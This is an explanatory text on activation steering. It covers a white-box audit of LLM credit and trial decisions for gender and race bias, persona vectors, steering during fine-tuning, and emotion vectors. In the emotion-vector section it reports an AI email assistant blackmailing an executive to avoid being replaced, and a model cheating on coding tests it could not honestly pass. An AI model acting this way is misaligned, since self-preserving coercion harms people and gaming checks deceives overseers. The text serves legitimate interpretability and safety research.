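When a bank asks a language model to rate a loan applicant as a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk, the model assigns a probability to each word, so an auditor can measure how sensitive the rating is to gender, much as TCAV measures how sensitive a zebra score is to stripes. In January 2026, Cyberey, Ji and Evans turned this idea into a complete audit in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They pushed the model's activations along a gender or race axis by several amounts in both directions, rather than by one very small step as in TCAV. They then compared the results with those of the usual black-box test, which changes the applicant's gender or race in the text.

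### The six steps

1. Establish the context: who uses the model, what goes in and what comes out. In the running example, a bank supplies a financial profile and receives "Good" or "Bad".
2. State the requirements. Each one names a concept and specifies whether the answer may depend on it. Here, the rating must not depend on gender.
3. Write the test inputs. The team turned rows of a table of applicants into written profiles, with gender given as "unknown" so that any change in the rating comes from the push.
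4. Compute a concept vector for gender from separate texts.
5. Steer the model along that vector on every profile and record the ratings.
6. Compare the average sensitivity with a threshold.

The first three steps require more knowledge of the bank and the law than of the network. For step 4, the team used the weighted mean difference described earlier. It computed the gender vector from sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect common gender stereotypes. It computed the race vector from texts in African American Language, a dialect common among African Americans, and versions of the same texts in White Mainstream English. Neither source is about loans, so each vector can be used in several audits.

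### From an activation to a sensitivity score

The steering formula uses these symbols:

- h is the activation of a profile at the chosen layer, and h₀ is the average activation of neutral texts.
- u is the concept vector, scaled to length 1.
- λ is the strength of the push, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
- k is the distance the activation moves when λ rises by 1.

The method first measures how far the activation already lies along the axis, then removes that part and adds the push:

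ρ = (h − h₀) · u

h′ = h − ρu + λku

Suppose a layer has two entries, with u = (0.8, 0.6), h₀ = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1). Then h − h₀ = (2, 0), so ρ = 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.6. Subtracting 1.6u from h gives (1.72, 0.04), the neutral point for this profile. If k is 2 and λ is 0.5, the push then adds 1 × u, giving (2.52, 0.64). The subtraction makes every profile start from the same position on the gender axis, whatever hints of gender its text contains.

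The scale k ties the size of the push to the model's predictions. The disparity score introduced earlier, the probability of a female word minus that of a male word, ranges from −1 to 1. To set k, the team measured the spread of projections between strongly masculine and strongly feminine held-out texts and divided it by the spread of disparity scores. If the projections spread over 16 units and the scores over 1.6, k is 10. A push of λ = 1 is meant to match a text with a disparity score of 1, for which the model predicts a female word with certainty.

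The team applied the formula at one layer to every token, with 11 values of λ from −1 to 1. For 1,000 profiles, that takes 11,000 runs per vector. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the outputs y. Because the values of λ balance around zero, the slope is

S = Σ λy / Σ λ².

If the average probability of "Bad" falls evenly from 55% at λ = −1 to 45% at λ = 1, the score is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. Wide pushes can detect an effect that levels off, which a very small step would miss. But a straight-line fit misses an effect that is the same in both directions. If masculine and feminine pushes both raised the probability by 5 points, the slope would be zero.

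### Invariance and dependence

A requirement can be for invariance or dependence, each with a threshold ε. Under invariance, the output should hardly respond to the concept (|S| ≤ ε), as with a credit rating and gender. Under dependence, it should respond clearly (|S| ≥ ε), as with an admissions decision and an applicant's grades.

The dependence formula ignores the sign, so a model that rejected applicants for having good grades would pass. An auditor should therefore also specify the expected sign. The invariance test can miss bias because S is an average. If a push towards "female" raised the probability of "Bad" by 10 points for single applicants and lowered it by 10 for an equal number of married ones, S would be zero. The auditor should also compute slopes for individual applicants or subgroups. The experiments tested only invariance by steering, and the team leaves vectors for qualifications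 to future work.

### Four simulated decisions

The team tested three general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, along with models adapted to law, finance and medicine. All have 7 or 8 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download.

| Task | Decision | Test material | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Convict or acquit; life or death sentence | 500 pairs of statements by a defendant, in two dialects | Saul-7B |
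| Credit scoring | Good or bad risk | 1,000 German applicants, 20 variables each | Fin-Llama3 |
| University admissions | Admit or reject | Grades, clubs, recommendation letters, university and first name | None |
| Medical exam questions | One of four answers | Patient descriptions with gender or ethnicity changed | Med-Llama3 |

The trial task is deliberately absurd because the statement is the only evidence and has no bearing on guilt. For the medical task, the team removed questions where the patient's sex could affect the right answer.

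On admissions and medical questions, most models showed group differences of less than one percentage point in the black-box test, and steering scores were similarly low. The team included these tasks to show that steering does not find bias everywhere. The results support that, but a small slope can also occur because a model is confident in its answer. The same change in log-odds moves a probability of 50% about 13 times as far as a probability of 2%. The admissions prompt mentions an acceptance rate of only 10%, which may keep the probability of "Yes" low. Reporting slopes in log-odds as well would help distinguish low bias from high confidence.

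Steering was sometimes the less sensitive test. When the admissions prompt stated race and gender as well as a name, Qwen's acceptance rate was 3.18 points higher for black applicants than for white ones, but two race vectors gave scores of only 0.88 and 0.14. For Llama, the two vectors gave scores with opposite signs, −0.15 and 0.25, though both effects were tiny.

### Credit scoring

In the credit results, a negative figure means the model gives men a higher probability of "Bad" than it gives women. The second vector comes from texts labeled with the writer's gender. People wrote these texts either as themselves or as someone of another race.

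| Model | Gender stated | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Single-sex names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −1.78 or −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* gives Qwen's two uncertain figures one way round in one table and the other way round in another.

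An auditor who only changed the word "male" to "female" would find a gap of 0.69 points in Llama's ratings and might conclude that the model ignores gender. Steering suggests that the ratings depend on gender much more strongly, but it might have created that dependence by producing activations that never occur in normal use. The names test avoids this problem because it involves no steering. The team removed gender from the profiles and inserted first names, using US birth records to determine what share of the babies given each name were girls. If the rating depends on gender, names that signal gender more strongly should produce a larger gap.

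They did in Llama, where the gap was 0.54 points using all names given to one sex more than 60% of the time, 1.26 points with a 90% cut-off, and 4.26 points with names given only to boys or only to girls. All three gaps had the same direction as the steering result. In Fin-Llama3, the result from names agreed with the steering result and contradicted the result from stating gender. Names with a higher share of girls also lay further towards the feminine end of the axis, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 across the four models. This is good evidence that steering found a dependence that ordinary text can trigger.

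The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. The jump from 1.26 to 4.26 points is suspiciously large, because a name that is 95% female already signals gender clearly. Names with no recorded exceptions may also differ in rarity, age or ethnic association. In Qwen, the gap shrank slightly at the last step, from 1.03 to 0.91.

The closeness of −4.26 and −5.11 is also partly a coincidence of units. The first is a gap between two groups, while the second is a slope per unit of λ, and the full range from masculine to feminine is two units. If names and steering act through the same direction, then

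gap between groups = S × difference in their average positions on the λ scale.

By this formula, single-sex names have the same effect as a difference of 4.26/5.11, or about 0.83 units, and stated gender has the same effect as a difference of about 0.14 units. A bank should next measure how much its real male and female applicants differ on the scale. If they differ by only 0.1, Llama's slope implies a gap of about half a point. If the applications contain names or other strong cues, the gap could be several times larger.

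### Does steering disturb the rest of the profile?

A push along the gender axis might also scramble what the network has represented about savings or employment. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues used first-order Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from one input variable:

index for variable i = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

The index for credit history is calculated by averaging the ratings of applicants with each kind of history, then dividing the variance of those averages by the variance of all the ratings. In Llama, the index was 0.33 with no gender or name in the profile, 0.34 under steering, and 0.37 with names.

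In the credit check, steering changed no index by more than 0.01 across the five most influential variables in each of the four models. Stating gender changed the indices by up to 0.02, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The check tested steering only from neutral towards feminine, not towards masculine. The admissions results were less clear-cut. The index for grades in Ministral was 0.63 without names, 0.58 or 0.59 under steering, and 0.69 when the prompt stated gender and race.

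This check would catch steering that damaged the profile, but it cannot show that the vector contains only gender. Suppose the feminine direction also contained a little of "long-term employee", so that steering along it lowered every applicant's probability of "Bad" by 5 points. Subtracting the same number from every rating leaves both variances unchanged, so every index would stay the same, and the auditor would attribute the drop to gender when it came from employment.

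Such overlap is plausible because the vector comes from texts full of stereotyped traits, and other sources of gendered text often mention occupations. Auditors could check for it by running the overlap test described earlier with vectors for the legitimate credit variables, or by training a probe for length of employment and seeing whether its readings change with λ. The audit also lacks a control with random vectors.

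### The race results

The trial results are harder to interpret. A positive figure means the model convicts black defendants more often. The prompts in the two black-box tests either gave the same statement in different dialects or named the speaker's race.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
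| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The most alarming figure is 19.66, for Saul-7B, a model built for legal texts. It falls to 4.62 with the second race vector. The effect is in the same direction with both vectors, but a court deciding whether to use the model would treat the two numbers very differently.

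The two vectors for Saul-7B come from different layers and have different scales. The slope is proportional to k, so a change of scale alone can change the score. Suppose the dialect texts spread over 8 units along the axis, but the model's racial disparity scores for them spread over only 0.4. Then k is 8/0.4 = 20, and λ = 1 moves the activation much further than any of those texts would. A wide spread along the axis with weak predictions about race would therefore inflate the score. An auditor should report k and the range of λ that real inputs cover, and push only within that range.

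All four models convict black defendants less often when the prompt states their race, which is the opposite of the result from steering. Plausibly, the models learned in training to avoid open racial bias and overcorrect when race is explicit, while subtler associations remain. The trial task follows earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues on this kind of covert prejudice against speakers of African American Language.

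The steering vector may also measure something other than race. A vector built from dialect may partly represent grammar or informality, in which case steering along it would test for prejudice against a way of speaking. That prejudice would matter in a courtroom, but it is different from racial prejudice. Dialect alone does not explain the results, though. If it did, changing the dialect of a statement should also have raised convictions, but in three models it lowered them slightly. In those three models, the second vector, which does not come from paired dialect texts, also gave nearly the same scores as the first. But people who write as someone of another race may imitate that group's speech, so the second vector may partly represent dialect too.

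Part of the explanation, according to Cyberey and colleagues, is that the models often associated a statement with a different group from the one on its label. An auditor could help to test this by running the recorded statements without steering and checking whether those further towards "black" on the axis lead to more convictions. The team did a similar test with names in the credit task but reports none for trials.

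Until someone runs it, which figure matters most should depend on how the model is used. The black-box test with stated race is closest to real behaviour if the prompts name the defendant's race, and the dialect test is closer if they contain only transcripts. The steering score is a sign that the model's decisions may depend on race, which is a reason to test other racial cues.

### Who decides what is negligible

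The audit ends by comparing S with a threshold ε. The paper proposes no value for ε, and the verdicts on the credit results depend on it. With a threshold of 1 point, Llama passes the black-box test at 0.69 but fails under steering at 5.11, and Ministral fails with the first vector at 2.36 but passes with the second at 0.93. With a threshold of 5 points, Llama fails with the first vector and passes with the second.

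A technical team can set a lower limit for the threshold ε, since ε is useless if random vectors or a routine change of example texts can exceed it. How much unequal treatment to tolerate above that limit is a legal and political decision, and the tolerance should be expressed in terms of outcomes. If a bank rejects everyone with a probability of "Bad" above 50%, a shift of 1 percentage point can change the decision only for applicants within 1 percentage point of that cutoff. They might be 0.5% of applicants at one bank and 5% at another.

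Regulators have not set a numeric threshold. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method with which EU-funded AI researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights. A slope of −5.11 could inform such a rating, but someone still has to judge which level it corresponds to. Whoever does so should fix ε before seeing the results, because a provider that sets it afterwards can always pick a value that its model passes.

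### What access the audit needs

The auditor needs to read and change activations at one layer, run the rest of the network and record the answer, but does not need gradients or a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in a credit audit |
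|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Change gender or names in the text |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Detect small shifts in the rating |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of its weights | Compute vectors and steer |
| White-box | Full access, including the weights | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, data and deployment details | Choose realistic prompts and applicants |

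One argument for deeper access is that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Black-box tests can reveal a failure, but no finite set of them can rule out others without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and that developers who know the tests can train the model to pass them. Llama's credit ratings may be an example of biased reasoning that passes such tests. Internal access can also provide evidence that a bias is absent. If auditors' classifiers could not recover an applicant's gender from the activations, that would be stronger evidence that gender doesn't affect the decision than any list of matched profiles, although a better classifier might still find it.

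*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum, pointing out that such tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and record what the system actually does. Steering results lack this last advantage, because nobody edits the activations when the system assesses a real applicant. The two kinds of test can be combined, as in the credit audit, where steering indicated a dependence that the standard test had missed and the names test then confirmed it on ordinary inputs. An auditor with only black-box access could also have run the names test, but would have had less reason to.

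Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe safeguards such as programming interfaces that run an auditor's code on the developer's servers, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality and independence rules like those for financial auditors. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, as a precedent for on-site work. An interface for steering could be fairly narrow, but it would still need safeguards because an outsider may be able to reconstruct the weights from some internal quantities.

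### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Apart from outright bans, the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. The law firm William Fry reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the credit check must concern an essential service, such as a mortgage or bank account but not a premium credit card.

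The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same list. Older guides give the previous date, 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, which is why European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

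A steering audit could serve several of these duties, though the Act does not require one:

- Providers of high-risk systems must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The duty belongs to an article about training and test data, so an audit of the finished model would be supporting evidence rather than a substitute for examining the data.
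- Some organisations that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Rijo gives 2 December 2027 as the start of these checks too. A sensitivity score could show where discrimination is possible.
- Providers must keep technical documentation that shows compliance. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the supervising authority when their work requires it, so an audit report in the file could reach them.

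Steering could also reduce the need for sensitive data. The amended Act allows providers to process data on race and other special categories to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. The credit and trial audits needed no racial data about real applicants or defendants. However, an auditor would need such data to find where real groups lie along an axis, and must know this to convert a slope into an expected gap between groups.

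Access to the model's activations is less certain. A bank that builds a credit scorer on another company's model must have a written agreement with the supplier covering the necessary information and technical access. The European Union's amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The agreement could include access to activations, but the legal text does not mention them, so a bank that wants to run a steering audit should ask for that access before it signs.

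The Act also does not guarantee an outside audit. Among the uses it lists alongside credit scoring, it currently involves independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so the provider of a credit scorer assesses its own compliance. For banks, the supervising authority is normally the national financial supervisor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, the supervisor can obtain full access to documentation and the training and test data, remotely where appropriate. It can demand source code only if the code is needed to assess compliance and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights or activations either. A supervisor could cite a conflict between two black-box tests, like the one over Fin-Llama3, as a reason to ask for more than documents and data.

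Many systems may be exempt from these duties. A private bank's credit scorer lawfully in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

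## Steering a language model and tracking its character traits

The credit audit measured a one-word answer, so the effect of a push was the change in that answer's probability. When a model writes whole replies, a push can change their content, but it can also damage the prose or leave the question unanswered. Steering whole replies therefore requires a way to score them, usually with a second language model as the judge.

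### The formula and its open choices

The usual formula adds the same vector at every token:

h′ₜ = hₜ + αv.

Here hₜ is the activation of token t at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. The formula does not specify which layer and tokens to steer, or the size and sign of α.

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations. If v has length 1 and a typical activation has length 50, then α = 5 is a push of 10% of the activation's length. Some teams scale v to length 1 and others don't, so the same α can produce pushes of very different sizes. Even similar scaled strengths can differ in effect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strengths of 0.02 to 0.03 moved the reading for a target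 emotion by about 17 in one model and 7,591 in another, largely because the two models' activations are spread out differently.

Pushing every token equally is convenient, but a written instruction doesn't work that way. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same replies through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user, and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They then trained a version of steering that sets the strength separately for each token:

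h′ₜ = hₜ + α · max(0, w · hₜ + b) · v,

where the weights w and the offset b determine from the activation itself how hard to push. On Llama-3.2-3B, with the coherence of the replies held at 80 out of 100, this raised the average trait score from 79 to 91.

Reversing the sign of a steering vector can change how well steering works, as well as its direction. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model continued passages in the style of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. Steering it from calm into storm was easy, but steering it back was harder. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a push towards joy left the text fluent, but a push towards anger along the same axis produced garbled profanity.

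### Too much strength, and the random control

People still find a workable steering strength by trial and error, although *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) offers the beginnings of a theory. In the *Typhoon* experiment, pushes ranged from 5% to 50% of the typical activation length. Strong pushes in the middle layers controlled the mood best, but the text became less coherent as strength rose. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) found a subtler problem with strong emotional steering, which can also make the meaning drift.

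Steering can make a model's output much less coherent and more likely to stray off topic. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The score for staying on topic averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 under two kinds of prompt. A report of a high trait score should therefore always include the coherence score at the same steering strength.

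The analyst should also choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and measure the result on another. Otherwise, the chosen strength's score will partly reflect chance.

Random vectors of the same length, the control recommended earlier, can also have sizeable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the share of outputs in a "social" category by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength. At the lower strength, the concept vector raised the share by 23.7 points compared with the random vector, and its reverse lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the concept vector raised the share by about 17 points and its reverse lowered it by about 24, so which direction appears to have the larger effect depends on the baseline.

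One random vector is a small sample, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each matched in length to the concept vector. Random vectors are also an easy control to beat, and vectors for neighbouring concepts are a more demanding one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used vectors that each make a model perform a certain task, and compared the vector for the right task with vectors of the same length for other tasks. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82 and the others had at most 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the wrong ones had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so an analyst who used only the random control would have concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the task.

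### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in *Persona Vectors*. It turns a short written description of a trait into a vector with almost no manual work:

1. The user names the trait and describes it in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. It also writes a scoring guide for a judge.
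3. The model under study answers half of the questions under each instruction, ten times each. This gives 1,000 replies per side. The other 20 questions are for testing.
4. The judge scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. The pipeline discards replies that failed to follow their instruction, such as a frank answer to a request for flattery.
5. The pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply and subtracts one side's average from the other's. It does this at every layer, and the user picks the layer where steering works best.

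The filter matters because a model with safety training often refuses to play an unpleasant character, and its polite refusals would otherwise count as examples of evil.

Chen and colleagues used the vectors to predict a model's behaviour before it began its reply. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and took the projection at the last token of each prompt. The projections had correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 with the trait scores of the replies. Most of this came from differences between kinds of prompt, and the correlations were weaker among prompts of one kind. Projections are therefore more useful for distinguishing a request for flattery from a request for frankness than for predicting which of many ordinary conversations will turn sycophantic.

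Readings can also drift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues projected three models' activations onto the main direction of variation among the roles the models can play. The models moved away from the assistant role most often in philosophical and therapy-like conversations, and generally stayed near it in conversations about coding.

These directions can form before chat training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model, while it was still learning to predict text. The vectors appeared early in this stage, and those early vectors still steered the finished model.

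### Which traits respond

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used the method to classify 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10. The remaining traits were classed as intractable, either because steering hardly changed their scores or because the model would not produce examples of them.

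All nine agent-related traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on habits that training discourages, including exaggeration and hallucination. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked ten of 17 traits as undesirable in a therapist, and all ten were steerable. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for desirable traits such as dependability, but found that even strong steering had little effect on a self-interested character. The effect of steering depends on the trait, the model and the method.

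Steering with two vectors at once can make them interfere. Among 171 pairs of traits in Qwen, both traits came through in 64, one dominated in 67, and both faded in 40. The traits were steerable in all 40 pairs where both faded.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of "evil", so the usual method had nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original. The average evil score reached 61.6. In the replies that still refused, the model often turned back during its written reasoning, after noticing that it was heading towards something harmful. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable of a behaviour.

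The study has no random-vector controls, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies, so the labels are a rough guide to where to look. Fully mapping one trait took around 13 hours on a graphics processor, though the unsteered score alone predicted the label for about nine in ten traits.

### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's character in ways the developer did not intend. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning would be the same as steering if it added exactly αv to every activation. Fine-tuning does more than this, but a developer can use a persona vector to measure the part of the change that lies along that vector.

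Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of flawed examples, from openly malicious replies to wrong answers in mathematics, and measured how far the average activation moved along each persona vector. These shifts correlated strongly with the trait scores after training (0.76 to 0.97). The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the scores for other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so a large shift is better evidence that the model has acquired some unwanted trait than of which trait it has acquired.

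One reason may be that all fine-tuning shifts a model partly in the same direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models, each fine-tuned from the same base to show a different trait. One shared direction made up about half the length of each model's shift from the base, and all 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine. Even with the shared part removed, opposite traits did not have opposite shifts. Before attributing a shift to the training data, an auditor should fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless examples and subtract its shift.

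The same projections can flag data before any training takes place. For a prompt x with a training reply y, let the model write its own reply y′, and compute

ΔP = average over the data of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v,

where a is the average activation over the reply and v has length 1. If a training reply about someone's essay projects to 5 on sycophancy and the model's own reply projects to 2, the difference is 3. Subtracting the model's own reply removes whatever the prompt alone would have produced. Chen and colleagues sorted collections of real chats in this way, and the examples with large differences produced stronger traits after fine-tuning than random examples did. This held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so the projection caught some data that a reader of the text would have passed. The method is expensive for large datasets because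 the model has to answer every prompt.

Later work supports the approach. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), examples written in an evil character moved activations further along the "evil" vector than examples of bad advice did, and produced a more evil model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false answers and measured activations along eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose the most, and they rose further when the data was more wrong. Running the data through the model before this training already showed the same three traits. However, that measurement tracks how false the data is, not how much the data will harm the model.

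### Steering during training

A developer who has to train on suspect data can keep the model from picking up a bad trait by adding the trait's persona vector during training and removing it afterwards. Suppose a model starts with a projection of 1 on the "evil" axis, and matching the training replies requires a projection of 4. Ordinary training changes the weights until the projection rises by 3. If the developer adds those 3 units with the vector, the weights need to change little, and the projection returns to about 1 when the vector is removed.

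*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on Qwen2.5-7B. After training on intensely evil replies, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without the defence and 33.3 with it. With milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%, so the protection depends on the vector's direction. In a model that was already evil, the method reduced the evil score by 61 points compared with ordinary further training.

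They also measured which way each training step pushed the activations. Training pushed the activations further along the evil axis without the defence and back with it. When they removed this part of the training signal, the defence became weaker but still worked, so the explanation above is incomplete.

The defense also interferes with learning harmless habits. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil replies in capital letters, the undefended model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for the defended model. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil behavior, but it also blocked the use of capitals.

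Chen and colleagues favoured steering during training because it preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserved refusals of harmful requests. They trained three models on hallucinated answers and measured how often each complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set for this purpose.

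| Model | Hallucination score with the strongest push | Harmful compliance, no push | Harmful compliance, strongest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector did much more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Training on the hallucinated answers had apparently weakened the refusals, and steering counteracted that. Steering can also have harmful side effects. With sycophancy data, Llama's harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and on a second set of unsafe prompts the larger Qwen's rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU and coherence hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only those two would have missed every shift. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences like Llama's could be noise.

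### Emotion vectors

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied concept vectors to emotions in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as "happy" or "brooding". To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which neutral text varies, since these reflect topic and style more than feeling.

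In one test, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The effect of anger depended on the steering strength, which a test at only one strength would have missed. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

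In another test, the model had to write code for requirements it could not honestly meet. Steering the model towards "desperate" rather than away from it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Some of the cheating replies sounded calm, so a reader would not have noticed the desperation that the vector had added.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's. They state that this does not imply any subjective experience, and that the mechanism may differ greatly from human emotion. The method could hardly show that the model has such experience, since the vectors come from stories about characters and capture the concept of desperation regardless of who is desperate.

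*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built similar vectors for open models from short first-person passages. It removed ten directions found in 96 neutral passages. In some experiments, it used random vectors at right angles to each other as controls.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

If the aim is only to change what a model writes, prompting it is usually simpler than steering it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with other methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and measured the result on five others. A judge scored the replies on nearly the same 0-to-2 scale as in the tests of the story axes. Their paper, *AxBench*, also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in text.

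| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
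| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a classifier's direction is a poor choice for steering. With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased.

The difference of means does not always score this low. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged about 1.2 with it, using matched stories and the best layer. *AxBench* instead took its concepts from labels that software had attached to autoencoder features. Many of those labels describe single words, and some are wrong.

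Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels also explain part of the autoencoders' poor result. They relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the features that best matched a tag, and chose a steering strength for each. These features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but less well overall than prompting. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

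Other methods have since caught up with prompting in places:

- Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at all layers, scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller Gemma and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, the replies became noticeably less relevant.
- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) improved on earlier vector methods by 48–70% on *AxBench* but still lost to prompting there. It beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.
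- *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. Its autoencoder method matched the target better than prompting did in several of them.
- On a personality test, *PERSONA* scored 9.60 with vectors alone, and fine-tuning scored 9.61.

Steering seems to do best on dispositions and worst where the reply needs knowledge. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, it matched or beat prompting for personality and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse at imitating public figures. Steering with a plain difference of means can be weak even for traits. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, at the same coherence as prompting, it reached a trait score of about 30 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 96 for prompting.

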